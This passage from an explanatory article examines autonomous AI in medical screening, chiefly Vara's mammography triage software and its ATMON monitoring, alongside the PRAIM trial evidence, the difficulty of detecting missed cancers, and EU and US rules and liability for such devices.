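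PRAIM, which Vara calls an important part of the evidence for its certificate, tested software that helped radiologists, who could still read every exam. To estimate the effect of autonomous use, Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as though nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Detection in the AI group was then 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the main analysis, and recalls were 15% lower. Radiologists had recalled 3,067 women whose exams were tagged as normal and found 45 cancers, so leaving those exams unread would have spared 3,022 women a false alarm.

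That exchange may be worthwhile, but the figure of 45 is probably too low. It includes only cancers radiologists found at that screening round. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged exam, compared with 30 on an exam without a tag or an alert. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged exams, while radiologists in the control group found 2.3. The difference could be due to chance or to the uneven way exams ended up in the two groups. Or the tag could have made radiologists less careful, in which case the figure would also leave out cancers they might otherwise have found.

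The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they do now. Removing the tagged exams would raise the number of exams with a screen-detectable cancer from 6 to about 14 in every 1,000 on their list. Nash and colleagues worry that doctors who rarely see normal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. They suggest keeping some normal cases on the list.

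The certificate allows Vara to sell the software for this use, and each country's screening programme decides whether to adopt it. In its announcement, Vara describes the product as available across Europe but does not name any programme that uses it to close cases.

### Monitoring and late errors

Vara pairs the software with a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets the threshold for each site and then tracks changes in mammography machines, system health, daily performance signals, the recall rate and the cancer detection rate. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

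Such a system could prevent some of the failures described earlier. When Google's mammography model recalled far too many women at its old thresholds in London, the problem was visible in the recall rate within two weeks. A new machine that changed the scores would probably show up quickly too. But Vara's release and its longer post don't give the limits or report how ATMON performed in tests, so the evidence that it makes autonomous use safe is mainly the company's word and an assessment that the public can't read.

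Missed cancers are much harder to monitor. If no radiologist reads a cleared mammogram, nobody learns of a missed cancer until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening, which in Germany is normally two years later.

The cancer detection rate is available sooner, but it would barely change after a serious rise in missed cancers. In PRAIM, the tagged exams contained 1.6% of the cancers found. If the number of such cancers tripled, overall detection would fall by only about 3%. By the usual sample-size calculation, a programme would have to screen more than a million women to detect that fall reliably. The median site in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month. A site that size could tell from its detection rate within a few months that the software was missing half of all cancers, but not that its misses had tripled.

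Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cases the AI has cleared. This helps, but at PRAIM's rate a sample of 10,000 mammograms would contain one or two visible cancers, too few to tell a good month from a bad one. A programme therefore also has to match cleared women against cancer registries for years. Returning a site to full reading protects women who come later, but someone would still have to decide whether to reread the stored images of those already cleared.

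### Clearing a scan and deciding on a treatment

All three systems decide whether a person needs further attention. These decisions can do serious harm. Clearing a woman who has cancer, for example, delays her treatment. But they differ from treatment decisions in what happens after an error.

| Error | Likely result | Can doctors reverse it? | Who finds it, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring a healthy patient | Worry and an extra examination | Mostly | A specialist, often within weeks |
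| Clearing a patient with diabetic eye disease | Delayed treatment, possible loss of sight | Often, if the next exam is in time | An examiner, perhaps a year later |
| Clearing a mammogram that shows cancer | Delayed diagnosis | Sometimes, but the tumour may have spread | The woman, or the next screening round |
| Starting chemotherapy that has no benefit | Side effects, some of them permanent | Doctors can stop it but not undo the harm | Usually nobody, for an individual patient |
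| Withholding chemotherapy that would have helped | A higher risk that the cancer returns | Often not | Usually nobody, for an individual patient |

The last column matters most for a system working alone. The next person in the chain reviews a referral and can correct it if it was wrong. If the system wrongly clears a mammogram, the missed cancer eventually becomes apparent, and researchers can trace it back to the image. A wrong decision about chemotherapy may be impossible to detect from an individual patient's outcome, so monitoring can't replace a randomised trial.

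Regulators have let devices change treatment without a clinician approving each step, but not on the basis of a scan. The closest example is probably automated insulin delivery. In 2016 the FDA approved a pump for people with type 1 diabetes that can raise, lower or suspend the background dose of insulin every few minutes, based on readings from a glucose sensor. A doctor still prescribes the pump and sets it up, and the user enters information about meals. If the dose is wrong, the sensor usually shows it within hours, and the user can eat sugar or inject more insulin.

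The Next Web reports that Flok Health won approval for an AI physiotherapist that the British health service allows to work unsupervised. The treatment is much milder than in the first case, and a patient can stop an exercise that hurts.

IDx-DR, ChestLink and Vara are not permitted to start, change or withhold a treatment, and Artera's FDA authorisations cover only prognosis. Judging by the insulin pump, a regulator might let an AI system make treatment decisions when each decision is small, feedback is fast and the patient can intervene. An operation or a course of chemotherapy meets none of these conditions.

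### Rules and liability

The European Union regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device. Its Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. ChestLink and Vara's triage software are both class IIb. Software that ordered or refused chemotherapy on its own would seem to belong in class III, which has stricter requirements.

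For these classes, a private organisation called a notified body examines the manufacturer's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark. The Next Web reports that Vara has not said which body assessed its software. The regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance for implants and class III devices but not for other class IIb products, so outsiders don't know exactly what evidence the notified body accepted for Vara.

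Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not require a doctor to review every case, which leaves room for autonomous triage. The Act treats AI in devices such as Vara's as high-risk, but according to The Next Web the EU has postponed these obligations to 2 August 2028. Vara presents ATMON, an automatic monitoring system, as the oversight the Act will require. Whether it is enough will depend partly on who receives its warnings and what they have the authority to do.

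In the United States, the FDA authorised IDx-DR through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Later products of the same kind can use the 510(k) route by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use and population. The population for IDx-DR is adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease.

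Other laws can prevent the use of a certified product. Nash and colleagues explain that British rules on medical radiation currently require a human to sign off each report, which makes autonomous reporting of X-rays illegal there even if the software is certified. Data protection law may also give patients the right to opt out of a purely automated decision with significant effects. Many might use that right, given that in a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

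It is unclear who would be liable for a missed cancer. According to Nash and colleagues, the instructions for commercial radiology software usually make the health professional responsible for every decision. That rule is hard to apply when no professional saw the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that chose to use the system. Nash and colleagues expect court cases to settle part of this.

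The EU's new product liability directive will help some patients because it counts software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must still show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her harm, although a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A single missed cancer may not prove a defect, because a system can perform exactly as certified and still miss cancer in one or two of every 10,000 women it clears. The manufacturer could also argue that a radiologist would have missed the same tumour.
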